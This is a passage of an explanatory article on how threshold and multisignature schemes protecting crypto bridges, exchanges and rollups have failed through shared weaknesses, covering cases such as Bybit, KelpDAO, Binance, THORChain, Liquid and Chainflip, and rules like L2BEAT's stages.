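Around New Year 2024, Orbit, a South Korean bridge, lost $81.5 million. The usual account, that the attacker obtained seven of the ten signers' keys, comes from a pseudonymous researcher, officer_cia, cited in Blockworks' *$80M lost in first hack of 2024* (2024). Rekt's *Orbit Bridge* mentions another possible explanation, a flaw that would let an attacker reuse an old approval without stealing a key.

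On 25 January, Ozys, the company that developed Orbit, alleged that its chief information security officer had weakened its firewall on 22 November, two days after he decided to leave. CoinGape reports that Ozys only noticed the change on 10 January. Ozys sued him for damages and asked the police to investigate, while also considering whether Lazarus was responsible, according to The Block's *Former Ozys security chief accused of sabotaging firewall before $81.5 million Orbit* (2024). These are Ozys's allegations in a legal dispute, and the company has an interest in blaming a former employee.

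The firewall explains the theft of seven keys only if Ozys's network led to all seven. Orbit would then have had a single point of entry, like Harmony, despite its higher threshold. Ozys's allegation does not establish this, but arithmetic makes a shared weakness likely. If ten independent holders each face a 5% yearly risk, the chance of losing seven or more keys in a year is about one in 12 million. If instead only one bridge in a thousand secretly keeps its keys behind a single defence, with the same 5% risk, a randomly chosen bridge has a one in 20,000 chance each year of losing them that way. That is about 600 times the chance of seven or more separate thefts. The rival explanation, a software flaw, would also be a single weakness that defeated the threshold.

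If Ozys is right about its former officer, he did not need to hold any of the keys to expose them, so a list of the ten signers might not have included him.

### Counting organisations instead of keys

Since a blockchain does not show who controls a wallet's keys, one company can create all ten keys itself in an afternoon and advertise a 7-of-10 threshold. Enforcing a rule about who controls the keys requires information from outside the blockchain and someone to check it.

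The best-developed rules of this kind apply to rollups, which are blockchains that process transactions cheaply and post the results to Ethereum. Many rollups have a security council, whose members hold the keys to a multisignature wallet that can change the rollup's software in an emergency. Such a council could take everything in the rollup's bridge. OpenZeppelin's *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* put that amount at more than $14 billion for Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups. OpenZeppelin is a security company and a member of Arbitrum's council.

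The members of Arbitrum's DAO elect the 12 councillors. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* requires nine of them to sign any emergency change, which then takes effect without delay. Routine changes also need nine signatures, followed by a waiting period. The constitution also sets a limit, "as a matter of best practice", that no more than three candidates "associated with a single entity or group of entities" should win seats. The stated aim is to prevent any entity or group from controlling a vote or even vetoing one.

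The wording leaves some doubt about how firmly the cap binds and how many seats it allows. It uses "should", where the rule against misusing emergency powers uses "must". Three seats in total is the better reading, because six would give one organisation a veto, which contradicts the stated aim. But someone could argue for three seats per election, and so six in all, because the cap refers to candidates "being elected" and each election fills only six seats.

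L2BEAT, a website that rates rollups, sorts them into stages, from Stage 0, where a few people have full control, to Stage 2, where software does. For Stage 1, L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* requires a council of at least eight participants and a signing threshold of 75%, or six signatures in a council of eight. L2BEAT counts several keys held by one entity as one participant, then works out the smallest number of entities that can reach the signing threshold. This number is the effective threshold, provided that compromising an entity exposes all its keys and that the entities have no links to one another.

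Ronin's original nine keys would fail this test. If each of the four unnamed validators had a different operator, L2BEAT would count six entities, too few for a council, and two of them could meet the threshold. A council with nine keys and a threshold of seven can still pass if one company holds two keys and seven others hold one each. That makes eight entities, and at least six of them must sign to reach the threshold.

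L2BEAT also asks for enough diversity among participants, "possibly coming from different companies and jurisdictions", but does not say how many of each. The council must publish its members' names or pseudonyms.

*The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) describes a more permissive version of the Stage 1 rule, with a 6-of-8 council in which at least three members, enough to block a decision, come from outside the main organisation. Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, first proposed the stages. The rollup Base also lists an outside blocking group among the Stage 1 requirements, though L2BEAT's current specification does not include one.

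### What each rule guarantees

Suppose an attacker who breaches, bribes or coerces an organisation gets all its signatures. If a decision needs k signatures and no organisation may hold more than c seats, the attacker needs at least k ÷ c organisations, rounded up. Arbitrum requires nine of 12 signatures and caps each organisation at three seats, so its effective threshold is at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 organisations. Blocking a decision takes four members, so an attacker needs at least 4 ÷ 3 organisations, which rounds up to two.

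With a cap of four seats, an attack would still require at least three organisations, since 9 ÷ 4 rounds up to 3, but one organisation could veto every decision. Lowering the cap from four to three therefore improves only the guarantee against vetoes. A cap of two would raise the effective threshold to five organisations.

The next table applies the same reasoning to the most concentrated council that each rule allows, using the minimum council size under L2BEAT's rule. Buterin assumes in his essay that each council member has a 10% chance of "breaking". The last column uses that figure for each organisation to give the chance that enough of them break for the council's power to be misused.

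| Council | Signatures required | Fewest organisations that can act | Fewest that can block | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside blocking group: one company holds five keys, three outsiders hold one each | 6 of 8 | 2 | 1 | 2.7% |
| Arbitrum's cap: four organisations hold three seats each | 9 of 12 | 3 | 2 | 0.37% |
| L2BEAT's count: eight organisations hold one key each | 6 of 8 | 6 | 3 | 0.0023% |

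The first and third councils have the same number of keys and the same threshold, yet the first is more than a thousand times easier to subvert. It resembles Ronin without the forgotten permission, because one company is one signature short of the threshold. Buterin's calculation gives the 0.0023% figure because his model treats all eight members as independent. He acknowledges that real members can collude or be compromised by the same coercion or hack, and he calls the requirement for outsiders "still far from perfect" as a remedy.

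The second row describes a worst case. An Arbitrum council with 12 unconnected members would be far safer, but the rule guarantees nothing better than the worst case. That worst case would not satisfy L2BEAT, which requires eight participants and would count only four.

Arbitrum's council once had a different kind of overlap. Nine members could make changes immediately, while seven could make them after a delay, and the group of nine was supposed to stop any malicious change by the group of seven. But according to a proposal on the voting site Tally, both groups were drawn from the same 12 people. Once seven had agreed to a change, only five remained, too few to provide the nine signatures needed to stop it. The real threshold was therefore seven. The proposal was to change the arrangement to meet L2BEAT's stricter rules, and both kinds of change now need nine signatures.

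These rules also have little force over a project that no longer wants the rating. In 2026 Scroll, another rollup, proposed in its *Governance Update* to dissolve its security council and give control to an administrators' wallet. A proposal published by ZK Nation would remove four individuals from the security council of the rollup ZKsync and keep eight organisations, partly because banks preferred organisations as members. Eight is L2BEAT's minimum, so a merger between any two of the organisations would leave the council one short.

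L2BEAT has also proposed a rule relevant to Multichain's other problem, the loss of access. Its *Stage 1 requirements update* would require a rollup's protections for withdrawals to work even if its council became permanently inactive. A reply objected that this belongs in Stage 2, because it drops the assumption that an honest council can intervene. A rollup can meet such a requirement because its software can process ordinary withdrawals without the council, but a bridge that needs signatures for every withdrawal cannot.

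### Connections that a cap on organisations misses

A cap works only if someone knows which organisation each signer belongs to. OpenZeppelin warns that identity checks can confirm a councillor's name without showing whether that person is a proxy or under outside control. Pseudonyms make this harder to detect, and L2BEAT accepts them. One person with six convincing pseudonyms could fill six of eight seats and meet the threshold alone. OpenZeppelin recommended at most three pseudonymous members for Arbitrum, which is also the most that could not veto a decision if one person held all those seats.

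Links between members can also form after the election, when a councillor takes a new job or one member's employer buys another's. In August 2026 the DAO voted to extend terms from one year to two, according to Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council*, which leaves more time for such links to form before voters review the council again. The DAO or nine councillors can remove a member early, but they first have to learn of the link.

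A cap also does not limit how easily an attacker can take over each seat. OpenZeppelin suggested letting an organisation on the council give separate keys to up to three staff members, any one of whom could sign for it. Someone would then be available at any hour, but an attacker would have three people to target. If each key has Buterin's 10% chance of failing and all failures are independent, the seat's risk rises to 27%. If every seat worked this way, the chance that nine of 12 fail would rise from about one in 6 million to one in 1,300. OpenZeppelin acknowledged the larger attack surface and judged the faster response worth it.

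The limits discussed here would probably have caught Harmony, which said openly that it stored the keys. They might have missed Multichain, where several operators had credentials for the servers and the connection between them was the name on a cloud account. An auditor could have found that connection only by asking each operator who could switch off its server or lock the operator out. Even organisations with separate owners, staff and accounts can rely on the same program to show them what they are signing.

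## Separate signers deceived through one shared source of information

A blockchain signature covers a string of bytes that few people can read, so signers rely on software to describe the transaction. If every signer uses the same software, a thief who controls it can show them all a harmless request and collect their signatures on a different one. The thief does not need to steal any key shares, because the signers use their own shares to approve the thief's transaction.

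### WazirX and Radiant

WazirX, an Indian exchange, kept customers' coins in a multisignature wallet that required four of six signatures. WazirX staff held five of the keys, and Liminal, the custody company whose website the staff used to review transfers, held the sixth. On 18 July 2024, three employees and Liminal approved what looked on that website like an ordinary transfer. According to WazirX, they had signed a change to the wallet's program that handed control to an attacker. WazirX lost about $235 million, which The Block's *Binance* (2026) estimates was close to half its reserves. The exchange had restricted transfers to approved addresses, but an attacker who can replace the wallet's program can bypass that restriction.

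WazirX blamed Liminal's website, and Liminal blamed the computers of WazirX's employees. Each later cited outside investigators who had found no sign of a breach on its own side. If the website was compromised, a single breach deceived every signer. If the computers were compromised, the attacker had to breach three of them, and Liminal, the only signer outside WazirX, still signed the transaction.

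Radiant Capital, a lending service, lost about $50 million on 16 October 2024. Any three of 11 signers could control its contracts. According to Radiant's post-mortem, a developer received a message in September that seemed to come from a former contractor and shared the attached file with colleagues for comment. The file infected at least three developers' computers. On the day of the theft, their screens showed a routine adjustment to Radiant's settings, while their hardware wallets (small devices that store a key and sign with it) received a request to transfer ownership of the lending contracts. Some attempts to sign produced error messages, and the developers signed again because such errors were common.

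The attacker compromised three machines at Radiant, as many as the threshold required. But all three infections began with a single message, because people who work together open each other's files. The developers had also run the transaction through a simulator, which predicts a transaction's effects before anyone signs it, and found nothing wrong. The simulation didn't protect them because their computers sent a different transaction to the signing devices.

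### Bybit's altered web page

On 21 February 2025 the exchange Bybit tried to move ether from an offline cold wallet, which required three signatures, to a wallet in more regular use. The signers used a website run by Safe, which makes the most popular software for multisignature wallets on Ethereum. The site showed the right address and the expected transfer, and three people signed, the last of them Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou. Bybit lost about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether.

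Investigators found no breach of Bybit's own systems. Safe traced the attack to the laptop of one of its developers, which an intruder had infected on 4 February. The intruder stole session tokens, the temporary credentials that keep a user logged in, and used them to bypass the second login step that Safe required. On 19 February the intruder replaced a code file that Safe's website sent to visitors' browsers. Sygnia and Verichains, two security firms that examined the theft for Bybit, found that the new code acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other address, which the intruder probably used for testing. Safe's other customers therefore had no odd behaviour to report. The intruder put clean code back two minutes after the theft.

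When a Bybit signer approved the transfer, the altered page swapped the transaction's contents before sending it to the signer's device:

| Field | Shown to the signers | Sent for signature |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Bybit's other wallet | A program written by the attacker |
| Amount | The ether Bybit meant to move | Zero |
| Type of operation | Ordinary call | Delegate call |

The theft depended on the last field, which made the transaction a delegate call. In an ordinary call, a wallet sends coins or instructions to another program. In a delegate call, the wallet runs the other program's code as if it were its own, so that code can rewrite the wallet's records. In a Safe wallet, one of those records is the address of the program that checks signatures. The attacker's code replaced it with the address of a program that let the attacker withdraw everything without any signatures, so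 the three signers had in effect lowered their own threshold from three to zero.

Bybit's signers used hardware wallets, which are supposed to protect against an infected computer. These devices store the key and sign transactions internally, so malicious software can't copy the key. But the device receives transaction data only from the computer, so its small screen has to show the transaction in a form that its owner can check. At the time, these devices generally could not translate a Safe transaction into plain language. They showed technical fields or a hash, a string of 64 characters that is computed from the whole transaction and changes completely if any field changes.

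The substituted transaction therefore had the wrong hash, and a signer could have caught it by computing the right one beforehand. That required a second program on a second computer, because the altered page could display a hash that matched the one on the device. Without an independently computed hash to compare, a signer would find it hard to tell a fraudulent transaction's 64-character hash from an honest one's.

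Five days later the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea and named the group TraderTraitor. Investigators from the security companies CrowdStrike and Mandiant later tied the same group to another theft, described in LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026). According to Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), North Korean military intelligence picks out system administrators, programmers and treasury staff and invents a story for each, often a job offer. The programmer who mattered most to Bybit's security worked for a supplier, Safe, and held none of Bybit's keys. An effective threshold calculated from a list of Bybit's signers would have been three, but the attackers needed to compromise only one laptop at Safe.

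### The poisoned data servers at KelpDAO

Automated signers can also be wrong about what they are approving. KelpDAO issues a coin called rsETH, which represents ether that customers have deposited. Its bridge used LayerZero, a system for passing messages between blockchains. LayerZero's verifiers confirm events on the other blockchain, as Ronin's validators did. Each bridge chooses its own verifiers, and LayerZero's developer, LayerZero Labs, runs one of those available.

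That verifier is itself a threshold scheme, in which several servers sign each message and a program on the blockchain counts their signatures. The servers get their information about the other blockchain from data servers called RPC nodes, some of which belong to LayerZero Labs and some to outside providers. False data from those nodes can lead the servers to provide every signature the verifier requires, however many that is.

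LayerZero traces the attack to 6 March 2026, when someone tricked one of its developers into downloading a malicious code repository. The malware collected the developer's session keys, much as happened at Safe. From 30 March the attacker used the keys to explore the company's cloud systems, and by 18 April had altered the running software on two groups of data servers. LayerZero had put the two groups in different regions, which protects against fire or a power cut, but one developer's credentials gave access to both.

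The altered servers gave forged answers to the verifier and correct answers to LayerZero's monitoring tools, so the monitoring showed no problem. The outside providers still had accurate data, so at 16:30 UTC on 18 April the attacker flooded them with traffic until they stopped responding, and the verifier fell back on the two altered servers. At 17:35 it signed a message about an event that had never happened, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. Kelp blocked the attacker at 18:23, before more coins could leave, according to Security Alliance's *Initial takeaways LayerZero DVN incident*.

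Forensic investigators found no evidence that anyone had taken the verifier's signing keys. The signatures were genuine, and the program that counted them worked correctly.

The fallback rule deserves as much attention as the poisoned servers. It existed to keep the bridge running when a data provider failed, but it let the verifier sign without confirmation from a source that had stopped responding. An attacker could therefore remove an honest source by flooding it with traffic, which is usually much easier than corrupting it. If the verifier had refused to sign until an outside source confirmed the event, the same flood would have stopped the bridge without emptying it. LayerZero says its verifier now requires agreement among several independent sources, spread across internal and external providers, hosting companies and regions.

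### Who chose a single verifier?

The forged message succeeded because Kelp's bridge required only one verifier, the one run by LayerZero Labs. LayerZero blamed this choice the day after the theft in its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026). In its full report in May, LayerZero added that the bridge had once required two verifiers and that Kelp had reduced the number to one. Kelp replied that LayerZero had approved the configuration, and moved its bridge to the rival system Chainlink, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN*.

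Both claims can be true. LayerZero acknowledges that its verifier used to sign for whatever configuration a customer chose, so at the least it agreed to be the only safeguard on a bridge holding hundreds of millions of dollars. The corrupted servers also belonged to LayerZero. Kelp's choice of configuration meant that LayerZero's failure was enough to lose the money. Each company had a commercial reason to stress the other's part.

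A detail in LayerZero's report suggests that two verifiers might have given less protection than they seemed to. An ordinary account, which needs only one signature to act, could change the bridge's settings. Unless Kelp had split that account's key in some other way, anyone who stole it could have switched the bridge to a verifier of their choosing. The effective threshold would have been one, even with two verifiers required. LayerZero now advises customers to give this power to a multisignature wallet with independent signers.

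LayerZero Labs also refuses to act as a bridge's only verifier, and it announced that the default settings would require at least three verifiers, all of which must agree. OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO hack* argues that even two independent verifiers would have made the attack ineffective. Independence matters because two verifiers that buy data from the same provider can both accept the same false information.

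Suppose, for illustration, that each verifier has a 5% yearly chance of being deceived through its own systems and is offline 5% of the time, independently of the others. The third column adds a 1% yearly chance that someone poisons a data provider that all the verifiers rely on.

| Verifiers required | Chance of a forged message, separate data | Chance of a forged message, one shared provider | Time the bridge is stopped |
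|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 6.0% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.013% | 1.0% | 14.3% |

The third verifier makes a forgery 20 times less likely if the verifiers use separate data, but it barely helps if they share a provider. Either way, the bridge stops more often, so the higher default is worth the inconvenience only if bridges also check where their verifiers get their data. LayerZero says that a customer can still override the default and choose a single verifier from another company.

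### Binance's signing service

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.34 billion from online hot wallets at Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Nobody checks each withdrawal from these wallets on a screen. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) explains that an automated system checks requests against the exchange's policies and then signs them, so someone who controls the system does not need the keys.

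It is unclear whether Binance had split any of these wallets' keys, so the theft may not have defeated a threshold scheme. It still shows that separate keys add little protection when one system determines what all of them sign.

Binance first blamed an engineer's laptop, through which an intruder had apparently submitted unauthorised withdrawals. It had found no sign of a leaked key, and a day later it said there were further points of entry. The analysis firm TRM Labs noticed that wallets on ten blockchains, with different types of key, had all produced valid signatures for the attacker within about half an hour. It concluded that the attacker could probably make the signing system approve any transaction, according to International Business Times' *Binance Hack Explained*. A second firm, Elliptic, found that another Ethereum wallet had sent $174 million directly to the attacker, which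 supported the same conclusion, according to The Block's *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (2026).

This was an inference from public transactions. Binance supported it in an initial incident report on 3 November, which described unauthorised access to its internal signing service. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) sets out the steps:

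- In June an engineer who worked on the wallet systems installed a tampered copy of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names.
- In September a second engineer went through a fake recruitment process and downloaded a coding test, which infected his work computer.
- On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet engineers, including the one they had targeted in June. On his machine they found a credential for installing software on Binance's servers.
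- On 29 October they used stolen credentials to install and run a program that gave orders to the signing service.

Unlike Sky Mavis at Ronin, Binance detected an intrusion and revoked the exposed credentials, but the attackers kept what they had learned about its staff.

According to the report, the losses continued after Binance had noticed them because the attackers' program could by then move coins out of the wallet without further approval from the signing service. An Ethereum feature called EIP-7702 lets an account authorise a program to act for it. Each authorisation carries a serial number and works only if it matches the account's current count, which rises with every transaction. A busy exchange's count changes constantly, so the attackers had the service sign 50 authorisations to make sure that one would match.

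Binance halted withdrawals, but the authorisation was already on the blockchain and did not depend on Binance's systems. Staff had to prepare a separate transaction to revoke it, according to Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування*, a Ukrainian summary of the company's report. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56 UTC, nearly four hours after the first. As at Bybit, the attackers had used a valid signature to change who could act for the wallet, so they no longer needed the original signers.

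The FBI blamed North Korea, and the sister of the country's leader called the accusation a "grave political provocation", according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). Binance described its findings as preliminary and subject to independent review. Bulusu (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*, that Binance had hired Mandiant and two other firms to examine its security. The misuse of the signing service is fairly well established because Binance's account matches the public transactions. For now, Binance's account is the only evidence of how the attackers got from the first infected laptop to that service.

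### Checking a request with separate tools

Signers can detect a false display by checking the request with a tool that does not depend on the first one. A Bybit signer could have entered the intended transfer into another supplier's program, on another computer, and compared the resulting hash with the one shown on the hardware wallet. Opening Safe's website on a second computer would not have helped, because the site would have sent it the same altered code. Separately written software also gives some protection against a flaw in the program that every signer runs.

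A signer who finds a mismatch can warn the others, so a forgery succeeds only if it gets past everyone. If three signers each make a reliable, separate check on half of all transactions, chosen independently, a forgery goes undetected 12.5% of the time. If each signer checks only one transaction in ten, it goes undetected 73% of the time. If all three rely on one colleague who checks half of them, it goes undetected 50% of the time. Requiring more signatures helps against deception only to the extent that the additional signers make their own checks.

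Checking takes time, some technical skill and a second machine, and it nearly always finds nothing. A team that signs 20 transactions a week for five years will sign 5,200. If three people each spend five minutes checking every transaction, that takes 1,300 hours, or $130,000 at $100 an hour, which is less than 0.01% of what Bybit lost. But a signer who skips a check saves five minutes today, and the loss it might have prevented will probably never happen. People also learn from frequent harmless errors, like those at Radiant, to click again when something looks odd.

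An exchange cannot check its daily withdrawals by hand. In *Erasing the Honeypot*, a newsletter hostile to exchanges, inbitcoinwetrust (2026) imagines an executive trying to verify 50,000 addresses an hour. At five minutes each, that would take more than 4,000 people on duty at all times. Speed is a reasonable argument for signing these withdrawals automatically, but not for automating a cold wallet that moves coins a few times a week.

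Automatic signers need an automatic check, such as a second service that keeps its own record of customers' requests and rejects any withdrawal that doesn't match one. The attackers at Binance bypassed the normal withdrawal procedure, so their transfers would presumably have had no matching requests. The service would have to hold a share of the key, because otherwise a thief could leave it out. It would also need its own administrators, since anyone who could install software on both systems could feed both the same false information.

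Signers could save effort by reserving the slowest checks for transactions that change a wallet's rules, which are rare. The attackers at WazirX, Radiant and Bybit all needed such a change, but they disguised it as routine business, so a signer who relied on the usual screen would not have known that a slow check was due. The hardware wallet, or the wallet's program on the blockchain, therefore has to identify the type of transaction itself. At Bybit, a device that displayed a plain warning about the delegate call would have given the signers a reason to stop without having to compare 64 characters.

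Such a warning would not have helped KelpDAO, where the request was of an ordinary type but the event behind it was invented. A verifier can catch an invented event only by getting its data from a source the attacker does not control. OpenZeppelin suggests asking what the worst result would be if an attacker took over each outside component, and argues that for a bridge, the worst result should never be the loss of all its coins. For a signer, those components include the website that displays the request and the server that supplies the facts, even though neither holds a key.

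## Separate operators running the same software or hardware

Signers who work for different companies and check every request themselves can still fail together if they all run the same program. In 2026 attackers emptied vaults at THORChain, Liquid and Chainflip, three services that had spread their key shares among many separate operators. As far as anyone has reported, none of these thefts required a forged web page or a fake job offer.

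### The faulty lockbox at THORChain

THORChain lets people swap coins between blockchains. It kept its coins in five vaults, and a separate group of validators controlled each vault through threshold signatures. According to THORChain, 12 validators in a group of 18 had to sign. Anyone could run a validator after depositing enough RUNE, the network's own coin, and the network assigned each newcomer to a vault at random.

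A new operator joined on 13 May 2026 with a deposit of about 635,000 RUNE. Two days later, according to THORChain's first report, it emptied its vault of about $10.7 million. It held one share and got the others by taking part in signing, apparently without breaking into any other validator's computer.

Shamir's guarantee that k − 1 shares reveal nothing applies to shares in storage. To sign together, validators must compute with their shares and exchange messages about the results. In THORChain's method, GG20, each pair of validators multiplies secret numbers without revealing them. THORChain's second report compares this to a lockbox. One validator locks its number in a box, and another can do arithmetic on the contents without opening it. The second validator adds a random number, called a mask, so that the first cannot work out the second's secret when it gets the box back.

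The owner builds the box, so the others need to check that it is sound. THORChain's software had three faults:

- it tested new boxes too loosely, so validators accepted one with a hidden defect
- it asked for proof that the locked number was small enough, but did not tie that proof to the number actually in the box
- it hid the mask behind a second random number that was too small, which gave away part of the mask

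With all three faults present, each signing attempt could reveal a fragment of another validator's share. The newcomer deliberately spoiled 864 attempts over about two and a half days, accepted the small penalties for doing so, and gathered enough fragments to rebuild the vault's key. One dishonest member was therefore enough to defeat the scheme, although the rule required 12 signatures. The deposit was meant to deter fraud, but THORChain puts the cost of a validator in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, far less than the vault contained.

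THORChain took its signing library from Binance, which fixed two of the faults in August 2023 and the third in 2024. Adopting any one of those fixes would have stopped the attack. THORChain's security team had reviewed the weaknesses, judged each harmless by itself, and focused on replacing GG20 entirely. In late 2025 it also checked its version against two published attacks and concluded that neither applied. Each judgement was defensible on its own, and nobody had publicly described how the three faults could work together. But every validator ran the library this team had chosen, so the team was in effect deciding for all of them.

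### What the automatic halt achieved

THORChain's validators constantly compare the coins each vault should hold with the coins it actually holds on the blockchains. If more than 66% of validators report a shortfall of over 1% on a blockchain, trading in that blockchain's coins stops automatically. The check detected the theft within minutes and had halted trading and signing on six blockchains within about 52 minutes.

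Human operators then stepped in, and 18 to 20 validators paused trading. A single validator can pause it for about an hour, and each additional one adds another hour. Any three can also vote to halt trading, signing and membership changes across the network. That full halt came within about two hours of a community member raising the alarm.

None of this could protect the vault's coins, because they were already gone. Validators also simulate each transaction and refuse to sign any that would leave a vault short of funds, but a thief with the whole key could sign without them.

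In its first report, THORChain credited its defences with containing the damage to one vault. In its second, it explained more convincingly that each vault had its own key, so attacking another would have required another deposit. Dividing the coins among five vaults probably saved more than the halt did. An alarm on failed signings might have saved even more, since one validator was responsible for far more than its share of them before any coins moved. THORChain did not track failures by validator at the time but is now adding that.

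### Liquid's unbacked coins

Liquid is a blockchain created by Blockstream. Its users hold L-BTC, each a claim on one bitcoin in a shared wallet. Fifteen signers hold the wallet's keys, and 11 of them must sign a withdrawal. On 6 September 2026, somebody withdrew about 4,000 bitcoin, nearly everything in the wallet, worth some $320 million. Narula (2026), who researches digital currencies, described the flaw the next day.

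Liquid hides the amounts in its transactions, but its software can still check that the total going in matches the total coming out. With only that check, someone with 10 coins could gain 4,000 more by creating one amount of 4,010 and another of −4,000, which still add up to 10, and then abandoning the negative one. A second check, the range proof, rules out negative amounts. It takes a lot of computing, so the software stored the results of earlier checks, and a mistake in how it labelled them let the attacker bypass the proof.

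The attacker created about 4,000 L-BTC and exchanged them for real bitcoin. Each signer's machine correctly confirmed that the L-BTC had been destroyed and that the bitcoin was going to an approved address. The address belonged to SideSwap, which handles withdrawals for customers without an approved address of their own, and SideSwap passed the bitcoin on.

DeFi Prime's *Liquid Network* observes that the list of approved addresses and the 11-of-15 rule both guard against stolen keys, but no keys were stolen in this case. The genuine signers all agreed to the withdrawal because they relied on the same faulty program to check whether the L-BTC was real. Narula argues that 100,000 signers would not have made a meaningful difference.

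SideSwap forwarded almost all the bitcoin in the system for one customer. It later acknowledged that it should have limited the size and speed of withdrawals and checked where the coins came from. A size limit would have worked even if nobody knew about the flaw, because it does not depend on Liquid's proofs.

The attackers claimed to be white hats, hackers who break in to expose a weakness, and returned 3,400 bitcoin on 7 September. They then demanded 10% as a reward. When Liquid resumed limited transactions on 18 September, it had 3,400 bitcoin, enough to back 85% of about 4,000 L-BTC, and users still could not withdraw.

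### Chainflip's 150 validators

Chainflip, another service for swapping coins, had far more shareholders than the other two. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) says that 150 validators held shares, 100 had to take part in a signature, and Chainflip replaced the key every three days. If each of the 150 holders had the illustrative 5% yearly risk of an independent breach, the chance of losing 100 shares in a year would be a decimal point followed by 90 zeros and a 1.

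On 21 November 2026 a thief took almost everything in Chainflip's Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), published two days later, says the signatures were valid but the attacker had produced them outside the network. The data firm Bitquery had already noticed a sign of this in the serial numbers on Chainflip's withdrawals. These had reached about 315,000, but the number on the Ethereum theft had 39 digits.

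The attacker gained access with a small deposit. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, a blog article based on the company's report, says that someone registered a validator the day before the theft with the minimum deposit of 20,500 FLIP, Chainflip's own coin. The deposit was worth about $10,000 at the price before the theft. The validator never joined the 150 shareholders, but registering allowed it to connect to them. Chainflip believes that a memory error in another developer's networking library then let the attacker run code on the validators' machines and copy their shares. With this type of error, data from a stranger can corrupt a program's memory and make the machine follow the stranger's instructions.

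According to Coinzeitung's *Chainflip-Hack traf auch Bitcoin-Tresor*, Chainflip has not confirmed every step. But a common cause is almost certain, because otherwise the attacker would have had to find separate ways into 100 machines within three days of the last key change.

Early reports put the loss at $4.86 million, which covered only the Ethereum vault. The Block's *Chainflip's losses climb to $12 million after protocol discloses 122.9 BTC theft* (2026) added 122.86 bitcoin, worth about $7.1 million. It also suggested that Chainflip had later moved about 10.5 bitcoin to protect them, but Chainflip's own report lists that transfer as a second theft. At the same price, it adds about $0.6 million, bringing the total to Chainflip's figure of $12.6 million. The second transfer happened about two hours after Chainflip paused its services, because a pause could not stop someone signing outside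 the network.

A fix for the library may have existed for years. Chainflip's node software uses a messaging library called ZeroMQ. Version 4.3.3 of ZeroMQ corrected several memory errors, according to the change log reproduced by pkgsrc.se (2021), and NewReleases' *github zeromq/libzmq v4.3.4* (2021) dates the next version to January 2021. However, no one has established that the attacker used any of those errors.

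Such errors can survive for years in software that many people examine. Bitcoin Optech (2026) describes one that was present in a widely used Bitcoin program from March 2017 until version 29.0, in 2025. An attacker could have used it to crash other people's machines, but only with enough computing power to produce a specially made block.

### Wallets on one brand of device

Hardware can link shareholders in the same way. Two brands of hardware wallet, COLDCARD and Ledger, had problems that would affect a multisignature wallet differently. The COLDCARD problem of July 2026 was a flaw in key generation, and the Ledger problem of October involved tampered devices.

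A key is secure because the list of possible keys is too long for a thief to search. A device that generates keys badly may choose from a much shorter list. Suppose, for illustration, that the list has 4.3 billion entries, the number that 32 random bits allow. A computer that tries a million keys a second would get through it in 72 minutes. Locking the device in a safe does not help, because the thief never touches it.

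A threshold also does not help if every share comes from a device with the same flaw. Once the wallet's public keys are visible, the thief can compare each guess with all of them, so one pass through the list of possible keys finds nine keys as quickly as one. A bitcoin multisignature wallet usually keeps its public keys off the blockchain until it first spends coins, which gives it some protection before then. If a 5-of-9 wallet has no more than four keys from the flawed brand, the thief is at least one key short. Corrected software does not repair keys that a device has already generated, so the owners also have to create new keys and move their coins.

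Tampering affects individual devices, so it matters who handled them before they reached the shareholders. A tampered device might generate a key that the thief already knows. Suppose 1% of sellers supply such devices. A team that orders nine from one seller has a 1% chance of receiving nine bad ones. If nine holders each choose a seller independently, the chance that five or more receive a bad one is about one in 80 million. Buying several brands from the same shop would therefore give little protection against tampering. The holders would be much better protected if they bought nine Ledgers from unconnected shops, but they would still be exposed to any flaw in Ledger's design.

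### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

If shared software is the weakness, the shareholders could run different programs. How much that helps depends on whether programs written by different people fail in different places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

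Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases, given their individual failure rates. They did so in 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same logical mistake, and others had made different mistakes in handling the same difficult inputs.

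From these counts, we can estimate how much diversity helped. Suppose a system runs three of the 27 programs, chosen at random, and follows the majority, so that it fails when at least two of them fail on the same case. On average, a single program failed in about 700 cases per million. The three-program system would fail in about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, it would have failed in about one, a roughly 640-fold improvement. Diversity therefore helped substantially, but multiplying the failure rates would have overstated its benefit more than thirtyfold.

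The experiment used students, one problem and random inputs, so its figures do not transfer directly to key schemes. Shared faults are more dangerous in key schemes because attackers choose their inputs and can use a case that defeats several programs, however rare it is. Comparing outputs exposes an error when two programs calculate different wrong numbers, but a signer only answers yes or no, so two programs that wrongly approve a withdrawal give the same answer.

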